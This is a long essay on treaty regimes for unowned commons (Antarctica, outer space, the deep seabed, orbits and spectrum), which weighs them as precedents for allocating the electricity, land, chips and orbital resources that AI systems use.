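# Treaty regimes for unowned commons as precedents for allocating resources to AI

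## What an unowned commons is, and which AI resources are one

An unowned commons is a place or resource that many can use and over which no state has recognised sovereignty, such as the high seas, the Moon or the deep ocean floor. Four bodies of international law govern commons of this kind, covering Antarctica, outer space, the deep seabed, and the radio spectrum together with satellite orbits. Some people who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) now look to these regimes as precedents. AI uses so much electricity, land and compute (the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run it) that companies and states compete for them, and no international agreement divides any of the three. Existing law applies directly to orbits, which no state may own. In January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to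 a million satellites that would run AI in orbit on solar power.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, above all science, and suspends the territorial claims that several states had made there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over space or celestial bodies, a rule lawyers call non-appropriation. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, describes this treaty as the backbone of space law and says that activity in orbit is developing faster than the rules. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) of 1982 covers the oceans generally. It also created the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to license mining of the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction, which lawyers call the Area. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that began in 1865 as a union of telegraph administrations, coordinates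 and records the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits.

### What it means for no state to own a place

International lawyers use the Latin phrase *terra nullius*, nobody's land, for territory that the first state to occupy it could acquire. Clipperton Island, an uninhabited atoll in the Pacific, shows how little occupation could involve. In November 1858 a French naval lieutenant on a merchant ship proclaimed French sovereignty over the island and sailed away without leaving any sign of it there. The French consulate in Honolulu told the Hawaiian government and put a notice in a local newspaper. France took no other visible action for almost thirty years. Mexico raised its own flag on Clipperton in 1897, stationed a garrison there in 1905, and had about a hundred people on the atoll by 1914. The two governments had meanwhile agreed to let the King of Italy arbitrate, and in 1931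 he gave the island to France. He reasoned that France had never meant to abandon it, so its right of 1858 still stood.

Clipperton was uninhabited, but much of the land that colonial powers took was not. They often called land "nobody's" because of how they judged the people living there. The International Court of Justice's *Western Sahara* opinion (1975) limited when land could count as *terra nullius*. The judges held unanimously that the territory was not *terra nullius* when Spain proclaimed a protectorate over part of it in 1884, because nomadic peoples lived there under chiefs competent to represent them, and Spain itself had made agreements with those chiefs.

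Other places are open to everyone, and nobody can own them. Lawyers call such a place *res communis*, a common thing, and the high seas are the standard example. The classic argument for keeping the seas open comes from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who published *Mare Liberum* ("The Free Sea") in 1609 while working for the Dutch East India Company. The company wanted to sail to the East Indies, and Portugal wanted to shut other nations out of the route. According to *Managing the Global Commons* (Schrijver, 2016), Grotius argued that something nobody can occupy cannot be property, and that something that serves one person while leaving enough for everyone else ought to stay common for ever. He thought that air met both conditions and that the sea did too, since a ship leaves only a track in the water.

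Grotius was largely right about ships but wrong about fish, though in 1609 he had little reason to know it. Once fleets could empty a fishing ground, one nation's catch reduced another's, and the freedom of the seas became what Schrijver describes as a first-come, first-served advantage for industrialised countries. States have since limited this freedom through treaties, including the whaling convention, under which a ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986.

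The common heritage of mankind is a newer and more demanding idea. It holds that a resource belongs to humanity as a whole and that whoever exploits it must share the benefits. The deep seabed is the main example. The British ship HMS Challenger found potato-shaped lumps of metal ore there in 1873, and nearly a century later mining them began to look feasible for the few countries with the machinery. Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed the common-heritage principle for the seabed in a speech at the United Nations in 1967, and states eventually wrote it into UNCLOS. States also applied the principle to the Moon in the 1979 Moon Agreement, but with much less success. Rabitz (2023), in *Mining Beyond National Jurisdiction*, counted only eighteen parties to that agreement.

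Antarctica fits none of these descriptions well. Seven states claim parts of it, most others recognise no claim, and the treaty leaves the disagreement unresolved. *The Maps of International Law* (2014), a survey of the categories, lists Antarctica in a footnote as a possible category of its own. Its broader criticism is that all these labels have often helped to legitimate the exercise of political and economic power. Grotius's argument for free seas, which served the trading interests of his employer, the Dutch East India Company, is a fair example.

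### Rivalry and exclusion

The legal label shows who may own a thing. Whether anyone needs a rule for sharing it depends on two other properties, which economists have used to sort goods since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1950s. A resource is rivalrous if one user's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. A chip is both, while sunlight outdoors is neither. A subscription television channel is excludable but not rivalrous, since one more viewer takes nothing from the rest. Fish in the open ocean are rivalrous, and nobody can easily keep a boat away from them. This combination causes trouble because each fleet does best by catching the fish before another fleet does.

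Grotius was asking nearly the same things. Can anyone fence the sea off? Does one user deprive another?

Both properties come in degrees and depend on the technology and institutions of the day, a point Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, takes from the work of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom. Barbed wire made open range excludable. Better receivers let more transmitters share a band, which makes spectrum less rivalrous. Orbits have become more rivalrous. In 1967 only a handful of governments launched satellites and orbits were nearly empty, so a rule that gave everyone free access harmed nobody. The same rule has a different effect when an orbit is crowded, even if the words of the treaty haven't changed.

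### Sorting what AI needs

Anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy it at almost no cost. People compete instead for the inputs needed to train and run models, and their ownership varies a good deal from one input to another.

| Input | Who owns it | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Law already in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight in orbit | Nobody | Hardly | No | Outer Space Treaty |
| Satellite orbits | Nobody | Yes, as they fill up | In part, through ITU procedures | Outer Space Treaty, ITU rules |
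| Radio spectrum | Nobody, though each state licenses its use at home | Yes, at the same place and time | By licence | ITU rules, national law |
| Sites on the high seas | Nobody | Little, so far | Hardly | UNCLOS |
| Metals on the deep seabed | Humanity as a whole, under UNCLOS | Yes | By ISA licence | UNCLOS, for its parties |
| Grid electricity | Generators and utilities | Yes | Yes | National law |
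| Land for data centres | Private or public owners within a state | Yes | Yes | National law |
| Chips and data centres | The firms and governments that hold them | Yes | Yes | National law |

Sunlight and orbits are best considered together. A solar panel in space takes almost no sunlight from other panels, so sunlight by itself needs no allocation. But the operator takes up room in an orbit with a good view of the Sun, and the frequencies used to send results to Earth. On the ground, sunlight comes with the land, and the landowner can keep others out.

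The link between AI and seabed metals is weaker than the table may suggest. Rabitz lists copper, cobalt and manganese among the metals in a personal computer, and seabed nodules contain all three. The Clarion–Clipperton Zone in the Pacific may hold more nickel and manganese than all known reserves on land. But car batteries, steel and power lines use far more of these metals than computers do. AI companies buy servers rather than ore, so seabed mining would affect them mostly through metal prices. The high-seas row is even more speculative. It refers to a data centre on a ship or floating platform, outside every state's waters but under the law of the state whose flag it flies.

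The last three rows list most of the resources AI uses today. None of them is a commons, because each is owned and some government can tax it, ration it or stop its export.

### Harding's proposal

The largest AI inputs already have owners, so treaties about the Moon may seem an odd precedent. The idea of using them owes much to Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, who now works at Cambridge University. In *Lessons from history* (2020), she argued that the AI community should take heart from the Outer Space Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the middle of the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon or knew what spaceflight would become. She counts the treaty's brevity as a strength, because the negotiators settled what they could and did not hold out for a complete code. In her book *AI Needs You* (2024), she calls AI, like space in the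 1950s, "a blank sheet for global norms".

Harding's case covers norms, specifically how rivals come to agree on limits and how early they can do it. It does not address who gets what, and this precedent could hardly help with that, since the Outer Space Treaty assigns no orbits or quantities of anything. Harding acknowledges that the drafters did not expect private companies to reach space and made no provision for companies buying and selling assets there.

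Her critics question the same point. Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on her book and two others, thinks the blank sheet is an exaggeration. He finds space a curious example for someone who wants wider public participation, because private interests now drive space exploration and Elon Musk, a leading figure in AI, dominates the American programme. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told the news site Quartz that a treaty would need a rule-making body to adjust the rules as the world changed. He also pointed out that businesses already use algorithms everywhere, which was never true of rockets in the 1960s.

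Khan's point about a rule-making body matters more for resources than for norms. A ban on military bases on the Moon can stand unamended for decades, but shares of a scarce resource can't stay fixed as newcomers arrive unless the newcomers get nothing. So the Outer Space Treaty could be a good model for the purpose Harding had in mind but a poor one for dividing electricity or chips.

In 2026, companies applied to put AI data centres into orbit. The treaty that Harding had recommended as an example applies to those projects as law.

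### Law in force and designs to copy

These two uses of a precedent are easy to confuse. *A Pragmatic Approach to Sovereignty on Mars* (Bruhns and Haqq-Misra, 2016) uses treaties in both ways. The Outer Space Treaty already applies on Mars, so the paper's settlement plan has to comply with it, and gives settlers exclusive economic rights over limited plots but no sovereignty. The Antarctic Treaty and UNCLOS do not apply on Mars, and the paper studies them for ideas. It concludes from them that states resist a strong central authority and that rich states resist any duty to share the proceeds, and it assumes that no workable scheme for Mars can include either.

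That is a lot to conclude from a few treaties. UNCLOS gives a central authority real powers over seabed mining and imposes a duty to share the benefits, and most states have joined it. The United States has not, and for a Mars settlement its absence might matter more than the other states' membership. But that argument is about power and timing, and anyone copying a treaty's design has to make it openly.

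The two uses also call for different evidence. To show that a treaty applies, a lawyer has to show that the conduct falls within its terms and that the state responsible is a party. Whether the treaty is wise doesn't matter. To recommend a treaty as a design, one has to show that it worked and that the conditions that made it work also hold in the new case. Those conditions may not hold when Antarctica is the precedent for AI. Rabitz notes that mining there would be profitable only if metal prices rose drastically, so governments that gave up the right to mine gave up very little, whereas governments that gave up chips would feel the loss almost immediately.

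An AI satellite is subject to the Outer Space Treaty and the ITU's rules, whether or not those rules are good precedents. UNCLOS would apply to a company that wanted to mine the international seabed (the Area) for server metals, at least if its government had joined. For electricity, land and chips on Earth, all four regimes are only models to copy. For every resource in the table, the Antarctic Treaty is only a model, since no AI project needs Antarctica.

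Each regime, whether as law or as design, has to specify who may claim, how much they may claim, on what conditions, who decides, and what happens to those who disobey. The old first-taker rule, as applied at Clipperton, illustrates these questions. Any state with a ship could claim the whole island. A proclamation and a newspaper notice were enough, and France did not have to settle the place or even leave a flag. Nobody decided between the rival claims until France and Mexico chose a king as arbitrator, and he ruled seventy-three years after the French landing. Mexico had kept a garrison on the atoll for about a decade and had to give up its claim, but only because it had agreed beforehand to accept the ruling.

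## Antarctica: suspending claims instead of settling them

France and Mexico could end their dispute over Clipperton because both had agreed to arbitration, but the states that claimed Antarctica never made such an agreement. Britain took Argentina and Chile to the International Court of Justice in 1955, and the court dropped both cases within a year because neither government would accept its jurisdiction. In December 1959 twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, which leaves ownership of the continent unsettled but makes it matter much less.

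### Seven claims, two reservations and an empty sector

Seven of the treaty's twelve original signatories had territorial claims: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Most of the claims are wedges that narrow towards the South Pole. Australia has the largest, at almost 5.9 million square kilometres, which it took over from Britain in 1933. Only New Zealand, the United Kingdom, France and Norway recognise it, and all four have claims of their own to protect.

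The British, Argentine and Chilean claims all cover the wedge between 53° and 74° west, which includes most of the Antarctic Peninsula, the mildest part of the continent and the easiest to reach. In 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay, near the peninsula's tip, fired a machine gun over the heads of a British team that was trying to land supplies.

The United States and the Soviet Union made no territorial claims and recognised no other country's. Each kept what Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* lists as a "basis of claim", a right to claim territory later based on its explorers' past work. No country had claimed the sector between 90° and 150° west, roughly a tenth of the continent.

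Under the old rules for acquiring territory, this arrangement was unstable. A state proved its title by what it did on the ground, so a weather station or a post office was also evidence, and a claimant that let a foreign station stand without protest weakened its own case. Scientists from all twelve countries had just worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957 and 1958, and their governments did not want to leave. Without an agreement, any of their stations could have led to a dispute over sovereignty.

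### Article IV, clause by clause

The first paragraph of Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) protects the legal positions of three groups of states. Under clause (a), no party gives up a claim it has already made by signing the treaty, which was what the seven claimants needed. Clause (b) does the same for any "basis of claim" a party may have from its own activities or those of its nationals, which covered the two superpowers. Under clause (c), signing does not affect a party's position on whether it recognises anyone else's claim, so Belgium or Japan could sign beside Argentina without conceding anything to it.

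The second paragraph covers conduct since the treaty came into force in 1961. Nothing anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty lasts can create sovereignty or be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim. No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

The word "denying" in Article IV protects existing claimants. In 1989 China opened a research station, Zhongshan, on a stretch of coast that Australia claims. Under the rules that gave Clipperton to France, decades of permanent Chinese occupation would be strong evidence of a Chinese title, far stronger than a proclamation read out on a passing merchant ship. Australia would have had to protest, or even try to remove the station, to preserve its claim. Under Article IV, neither country's stations strengthen its case for the territory, and Australia doesn't weaken its claim by leaving Zhongshan in place. China gets data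 and a presence on the coast but no land, and neither government has any legal reason to care how long the other stays.

Article IV removed the legal reward for occupying territory but left some political rewards in place, and states have continued to make symbolic gestures. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay, where in January 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the continent. Chile arranged an Antarctic birth of its own a few years later. Under the article's second paragraph, neither birth had any legal effect on the claims. But that paragraph applies only "while the present Treaty is in force", and although the treaty has no end date, a government that fears its collapse may still want people and buildings there if it happens. Bases also help a state earn a vote in treaty meetings.

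The number of claimants is still seven, and the 1982 war between Britain and Argentina is decent evidence that the treaty helped keep the peace. The two countries fought over the Falkland Islands and South Georgia, and British forces retook Southern Thule, an island just north of 60°S, where the treaty area begins. Neither side carried the war south of that line, although their Antarctic claims overlap almost completely. However, an armed force would have found little worth taking there.

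### The mining convention that never came into force

Article IV did not settle who could use Antarctica's resources. The treaty has no provision on minerals, and it preserves the rights that all states have on the high seas south of 60°, including fishing. The lack of a rule on minerals did little harm while nobody wanted to drill. But if an oil company had wanted to drill in the sector that Australia claims, Australia would have insisted that only it could license the well, and the United States would have replied that Australia had no sovereignty there. Neither could have given way without conceding the question of sovereignty that Article IV had set aside, and few companies would invest in a well with a disputed title.

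The states with a vote in Antarctic Treaty decisions, known as consultative parties, spent six years on this problem. In June 1988 they adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. It would have banned all mining outside its own procedure, which would have allowed mining in stages.

Prospecting needed only nine months' notice and gave the prospector no right to any minerals found. Before anyone could explore a deposit in detail, a government had to ask a new commission to open an area for a particular mineral. The commission could open it only by consensus, which the convention defined as the absence of a formal objection. A sponsoring state had to apply for permits on a company's behalf and certify that the company had the money and the technical skill.

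Each area the commission opened would have had its own committee of ten states. Four seats would have gone to claimants, including any state claiming that area, and six to non-claimants, always including the United States and the Soviet Union. At least three of the ten had to be developing countries. Approving a mining plan required two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. If all ten voted, a plan needed seven votes, including at least three from claimants and four from non-claimants, so two claimants or three non-claimants could block it.

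The committee would also have decided who got which block of ground. It would set a period for applications and treat all those received within it as simultaneous, so a state gained nothing by rushing. It could limit how many blocks any one state held. If two applicants wanted the same block and could not agree between themselves, the application with the broadest participation, especially by developing countries, took priority. The winner received exclusive rights to explore, and to mine if it later obtained a second permit. In return it paid levies to cover the costs of the system, along with payments similar to taxes or royalties.

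Any surplus that reached the commission was to go mainly to Antarctic research, with some regard for the states most directly interested in the area. This falls well short of the common heritage of mankind principle. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind*, the principle appears nowhere in the Antarctic agreements, and the seven sovereignty claims make it impossible to apply there. A government that believes it owns part of Antarctica will not agree that the ore beneath it belongs to everybody.

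The convention's final clauses required ratification by sixteen consultative parties, including every state needed to fill the committees for every part of Antarctica. Because the committees reserved seats for the states claiming each area, any one of the seven claimants could block the convention by not ratifying it.

On 22 May 1989, Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his country opposed mining in Antarctica and would not sign the convention. France's prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him that August. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* gives environmental reasons. The two leaders thought mining was incompatible with protecting a fragile region that scientists needed for monitoring global change. The program is a government agency describing its own government's decision, but the timing is consistent with its account. An Argentine supply ship,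 the *Bahía Paraíso*, had run aground off the peninsula in January and leaked diesel, and the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled oil in Alaska in March. As a claimant, Australia also had reason to dislike the convention, because states that rejected its claim would have sat on the committees licensing mines in its sector. Nineteen states signed the convention and none ratified it.

### What can happen to the mining ban after 2048

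The consultative parties negotiated the replacement in less than a year and adopted it in Madrid on 4 October 1991 as the Protocol on Environmental Protection. Article 7 prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research." The protocol came into force on 14 January 1998, once all 26 states that had been consultative parties in 1991 had ratified it.

The mining ban has no end date, but the procedure for amending it changes on 14 January 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program calls it a common misconception that the ban lasts fifty years and expires in 2048.

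Until then, any change needs the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties. Afterwards, any one of them can demand a review conference under Article 25 of the protocol. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties, provided the majority includes three-quarters of the 1991 consultative parties (20 of 26). The amendment takes effect only when three-quarters of the current consultative parties (22 of 29) have ratified it, including all 26 of the 1991 parties. Any one of those 26 states can therefore keep the ban in place indefinitely by declining to ratify.

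A proposal to lift the ban also has to include binding rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions, and those rules must protect every position that Article IV protects. In practice, negotiators would have to write something like the 1988 convention again and then persuade Australia and France to ratify it.

The one way round the veto is to leave the protocol. If a review conference adopts an amendment that has not come into force within three years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. No party could leave this way before 2053, and then only if at least twenty of the original 26 had voted for the amendment.

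A ban on mining fits Article IV much better than a licence does. Licensing a mine requires somebody to grant the permit and collect the royalty, and both acts suggest ownership. A ban implies no owner, so Britain, Chile and Argentina could each accept it for the territory that all three claim. They also gave up little income by accepting it. Rabitz argues that Antarctic mining would be profitable only if metal prices rose drastically, and four scholars writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs expect no mining there for decades. States may have accepted the ban as much because of its timing as because of its design.

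### Krill, which people want now

Governments could postpone deciding who owns the ice because nobody lost much by waiting. A krill fleet that waits a year, however, loses that year's catch. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty can stop a state from turning fishing into a territorial claim, but it doesn't set how much each fleet may take, and the states of the region have had to work that out separately. Electricity and chips are much more like krill than like ore under the ice, because delaying their use means losing some of it.

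Krill are small shrimp-like animals that penguins, seals and whales eat. Companies process them into omega-3 supplements and feed for fish farms. A 1980 convention within the Antarctic Treaty system put the krill fishery under the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR). The commission has 27 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure.

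The members set a catch limit of 5.61 million tonnes a year for Area 48, which covers about 3.5 million square kilometres of ocean on the Atlantic side of Antarctica. They agreed that fishing would stop at a "trigger level" of 620,000 tonnes until they had agreed how to divide the full amount among smaller zones. They have never done so, and the trigger level, about 11 per cent of the formal limit, remains the effective limit.

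The krill catch limit of 620,000 tonnes applies to the whole fleet. No country owns a share, so all ships fish until the total reaches the limit and then stop, which favours whoever fishes fastest. According to The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026), about eleven vessels fished in the 2026 season. Ships run by one Norwegian company, Aker QRILL, have taken about 63 per cent of the catch over the past decade.

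For years a second rule, Conservation Measure 51-07, spread the catch over four zones. It limited the catch in the zone around the Antarctic Peninsula, where many penguins breed, to 155,000 tonnes, a quarter of the trigger level. The rule had an expiry date, and CCAMLR's *Performance Review 2* (2025) records that the 2024 meeting reached no consensus on a new approach to managing krill and did not renew it. *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that China and Russia blocked the renewal.

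In 2025 the fleet reached the trigger level for the first time, and the season closed on 1 August. In 2026 the season closed on 12 August, more than three months early. Some observers quoted in Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) blame the lapse of the zone rule. The lapse probably contributed, because ships no longer had to leave the peninsula when its quota ran out. Another cause, according to Walters, is that the industry now seems able to take the full allowance much faster than it used to.

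The chief executive of Aker BioMarine, which sells products made from Aker QRILL's catch, told The Fish Site that closing the fishery when it reaches the catch limit shows the management is working as it should. His argument is reasonable for the total catch, since the fleet takes less than one per cent of the krill in the area, which scientists estimated at about 63 million tonnes in 2019. Nearly 90 per cent of the 2026 peninsula catch came after 1 April, outside the penguins' breeding season. The industry has also kept its ships out of 74,000 square kilometres around the colonies for part of each year since 2019.

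CCAMLR's Scientific Committee called the concentration of fishing "not precautionary", according to Eco News' *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year* (2026), which carries the argument of the conservation campaign Antarctica2030. Penguins with chicks to feed hunt close to their colonies, so a catch of one per cent of the ocean's krill could be a large part of what they can reach. The 2019 estimate predates some of the worst losses of sea ice. The head of Aker QRILL, the largest krill user, also wants the rules to require that catches be spread out, so that this no longer depends on where the krill and the ships go each year. The company and its critics therefore agree that the fishery needs a rule on location, but it still doesn't have one.

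At the October 2025 meeting, the members failed to reach consensus on two proposals. Norway wanted to raise the limit from 620,000 tonnes to nearly 1.2 million under a new management system. The European Union and others wanted to replace the lapsed zone rule.

The members have also made little progress on marine reserves. In 2009 they agreed to create a network of protected areas across the Southern Ocean, but they have created only two, one south of the South Orkney Islands and one in the Ross Sea, agreed in 2016. Since 2017 Chile and Argentina have been proposing a third, covering about 455,000 square kilometres around the peninsula. Together with the other proposed reserves, it would protect 26 per cent of the Southern Ocean (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). On 30 October 2026 the members ended two weeks of talks in Hobart without approving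 any of them, the tenth year in a row without a new reserve. They also failed to agree on new krill rules (Heilprin 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*).

Decision by consensus has kept Antarctica closed to mining and the sea around it open to fishing. Without agreement, the ore stays in the ground and the sea stays open, so a single objector can block either a mine or a marine reserve. The trigger level had no expiry date and survived Norway's attempt to raise it. The zone rule had an expiry date, perhaps to win over a reluctant member, which allowed any later objector to end the rule by refusing to renew it, as China and Russia did.

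The next attempt is due in 2027. China tabled its own reserve proposal in 2026, and the members agreed to meet before the next annual session to work on the peninsula reserve and the krill rules together. Supporters quoted in Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), another Antarctica2030 release, see this as a sign that the deadlock is breaking.

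## Outer space: no sovereignty and no allocator

The commission that manages fishing around Antarctica often fails to agree, but it meets every year, and krill fishing stops when the catch reaches the commission's limit. Outer space has no such commission. The Outer Space Treaty took several ideas from the Antarctic Treaty, including peaceful use, stations open to visitors from other countries, and the principle that a state gains no title to a place by being there. It left out the regular meetings where the Antarctic parties add new rules. Two countries might want to land on the same ridge near the Moon's south pole, where the Sun shines for most of the year and the craters below hold ice. The treaty prevents either from owning the ridge, but it has no procedure for deciding which may land there.

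### The five articles that bear on claims

Article I of the *Outer Space Treaty* makes space "free for exploration and use by all States" on a basis of equality, with free access to every part of the Moon and other celestial bodies. It also requires that exploration and use benefit all countries, whatever their level of development, and describes both activities as the province of all mankind. The clause specifies no payment or recipient, though its language resembles that of common heritage. In 1996 the UN General Assembly declared that states are free to decide how they cooperate.

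Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating any part of space, whether they claim sovereignty over it, use it, occupy it or rely on "any other means". A proclamation from a passing ship was enough for title to Clipperton Island, but neither a proclamation nor a century of living on the Moon would give a state title there. In November 1969 the US Congress passed a law declaring that planting the American flag on the Moon was a gesture of national pride and not a claim.

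Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let private firms in. Firms may operate in space, provided that a state authorises them, supervises them continually and answers internationally for what they do. A company that wants to mine the Moon or launch satellites therefore needs authorisation from its own government. For satellites, the government must also notify the ITU of the frequencies and orbital positions.

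Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it wherever it goes, and landing on the Moon doesn't change who owns it. Nobody else may tow a lander away without permission, even if it no longer works. No one owns the ground beneath it, but no one else can use that ground while the lander is there.

Article IX requires each state to act with "due regard" for the interests of the others. A state that has reason to think its plans would cause potentially harmful interference must consult the affected states first, and a state that expects such interference may ask for consultations. The article doesn't define harmful interference or require the states to reach agreement. Governments have hardly ever used the procedure formally. China held no consultations before it destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a 2007 missile test,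 which scattered thousands of fragments through orbits that other countries use.

Articles VIII and IX favour whoever arrives first, since other states may not touch the first lander and must avoid interfering with it. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, expect the first nations on the Moon to take the best sites and leave latecomers whatever doesn't get in the way. The two astronomers point out that the treaty's 118 parties have no enforcement mechanism and no definitive way to settle disputes. Article IX also requires the first arrival to show newcomers due regard, but a newcomer can only argue for it, while the first arrival already occupies the site.

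### Whether a miner owns the ice

Governments broadly agree that nobody can own a ridge on the Moon. They disagree about whether someone who digs ice out of the crater below it can own that ice, because the Outer Space Treaty has no provision on extraction.

The best argument for ownership of extracted space resources is an analogy to fishing. No state may own any part of the high seas, but a crew owns the fish it catches. Luxembourg's government used this comparison when it proposed a law on space mining. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty also gives states the freedom to use space, and some uses consume resources, as when an astronaut melts ice to drink. Past practice also supports ownership. The Apollo crews brought home 382 kilograms of rock and soil, Soviet probes returned about 300 grams, and no other state objected when the two governments treated the material as their own. In 1993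 Sotheby's auctioned three specks of Soviet lunar soil for $442,500.

The 1979 Moon Agreement is much stricter than the Outer Space Treaty, but its ban on ownership covers only natural resources "in place". Space Renaissance International, which campaigns for private settlement of space, infers in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) that rock can be owned once somebody has removed it.

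Opponents start from the closing words of Article II, which bars national appropriation "by any other means". They argue that a company that removes all the ice from a crater has taken everything of value in it, and that a company that mines out a small asteroid has taken the whole asteroid. Fish reproduce, whereas lunar ice does not return on any timescale that matters to a miner. The law of the sea expressly lists fishing among the freedoms of the high seas, but most states have accepted that nobody may take minerals from the seabed below without an international licence. A deposit of ice resembles those minerals more than it resembles fish. The Apollo rocks were scientific samples, and Article I protects scientific investigation separately.

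A further objection is that a parliament declaring that its citizens will own lunar ore is exercising a power over the Moon that usually belongs to a sovereign. *Iran Statement at the 65 Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS* (2026), delivered at the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, takes Articles I and II to rule out appropriation by private entities and individuals as well as by states. At least one individual, the American Gregory Nemitz, has tested the point. He registered a claim to the asteroid Eros in 2000 and billed NASA $20 for a century's parking when its probe landed there the next year. A federal court dismissed his lawsuit in 2004.

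The fishing analogy shows that people can own what they take from a place nobody owns, but not that they may take as much as they like. On the high seas, the freedom to do so gave industrial fleets the advantage that Schrijver described. The seabed comparison shows that states can refuse to treat minerals like fish, but also that they needed a new treaty to do so, and very few states have joined the equivalent treaty for the Moon. The wording of the 1967 treaty and the practice since then make the case for ownership somewhat stronger than the case against it. The case for unlimited first-come ownership is much weaker, given the treaty's clause on benefiting all countries.

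### The Moon Agreement

The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in December 1979, while states were still negotiating UNCLOS. Both treaties use the concept of the common heritage of mankind, which Article 11 of the Moon Agreement applies to the Moon and its natural resources. The agreement also covers the rest of the solar system except Earth. Parties may collect samples and use lunar minerals to support their missions. They undertake to set up an international regime for commercial mining when exploitation "is about to become feasible". That regime must manage the resources rationally and share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to lunar exploration.

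In the agreement, the parties therefore promised to create an allocator, but they have not done so. The agreement contains no licensing procedure or formula for shares, and the parties have never convened the conference that would write them. It came into force in 1984 with five ratifications. Rabitz counted eighteen parties, but Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn.

None of the leading space powers joined the Moon Agreement. Exovera (2025), a consultancy, attributes the absence of China, the United States and Russia to a shared scepticism about international control of lunar and asteroid resources. American scepticism is well documented. American space enthusiasts lobbied hard against ratification around 1980, and an executive order of April 2020 directed the State Department to object to any suggestion that the agreement reflected customary law, which would bind states that had never signed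 it.

Not all the remaining parties to the Moon Agreement have kept their distance from the American approach. At the April 2026 session of the UN committee's legal subcommittee, Türkiye urged other states to ratify all five UN space treaties, as it has done. The Philippines told the same session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*, that it had recently signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles that endorses mining. The Philippines belongs to the Moon Agreement but has not yet ratified the Outer Space Treaty. It can probably remain in both the Moon Agreement and the Accords for now, because the Agreement leaves the terms of commercial mining to a future regime, and until one exists there is little for the Accords to contradict.

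### Ownership by national law

In November 2015 the United States enacted the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act. It entitles American citizens, including companies, to own, transport, use and sell any space resource they obtain, subject to the country's international obligations. The act also disclaims any American sovereignty or exclusive right over a celestial body (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026, *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*). Congress thus adopted the fishing argument, that people can own the fish they catch in a sea no one owns.

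Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Luxembourg's law opens by stating that space resources can be owned, and companies with a registered office there can seek authorisation, whoever their shareholders are. Luxembourg's delegate told the UN legal subcommittee in April 2026 that the law gives the state effective oversight of private operators. That is a fair defence under Article VI, which requires such supervision, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Luxembourg is granting title to resources outside its territory.

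In 2020 NASA awarded four contracts, worth $25,001 altogether, to companies that agreed to collect a little lunar soil, photograph it, and transfer ownership to the agency while the soil was still on the Moon. One company had bid a single dollar. NASA had no use for the soil there, but wanted the sale to set a precedent.

These laws settle who owns ore after extraction, in the courts of the country that passed them, but they cannot settle who gets to dig. A company with an American permit and a company with a Japanese one could plan to mine the same crater with equally valid permits, and neither government has authority over the other's company. American policy discourages any shared body that might choose between them. The executive order of April 2020 also states that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons. Space is still an unowned commons, but Washington rejects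 the word because other governments have tried to attach common management and shared proceeds to it.

### Safety zones

The Artemis Accords are named after NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. Eight countries signed them in October 2020, and seventy had signed by August 2026, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). The Accords are not binding, do not amend the Outer Space Treaty and have no enforcement body. China and Russia, which plan a lunar base together, have not signed.

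The signatories of the Artemis Accords affirm that extracting resources is not in itself the kind of appropriation that Article II forbids. There are seventy signatories, more than half as many as the treaty's parties, so their position is some evidence of how governments read it. But under the general law of treaties, later practice settles a treaty's meaning only if it shows that the parties as a whole agree, and several of them plainly don't.

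The Accords introduce the safety zone, an area around an operation where other activity could reasonably cause harmful interference. The state responsible for the operation announces the zone's location and the kind of work inside it, and notifies the UN Secretary-General. Signatories agree to respect reasonable zones and to coordinate with the operator before entering one. A zone's size should fit the operation and follow accepted engineering principles, and the zone should end when the operation does.

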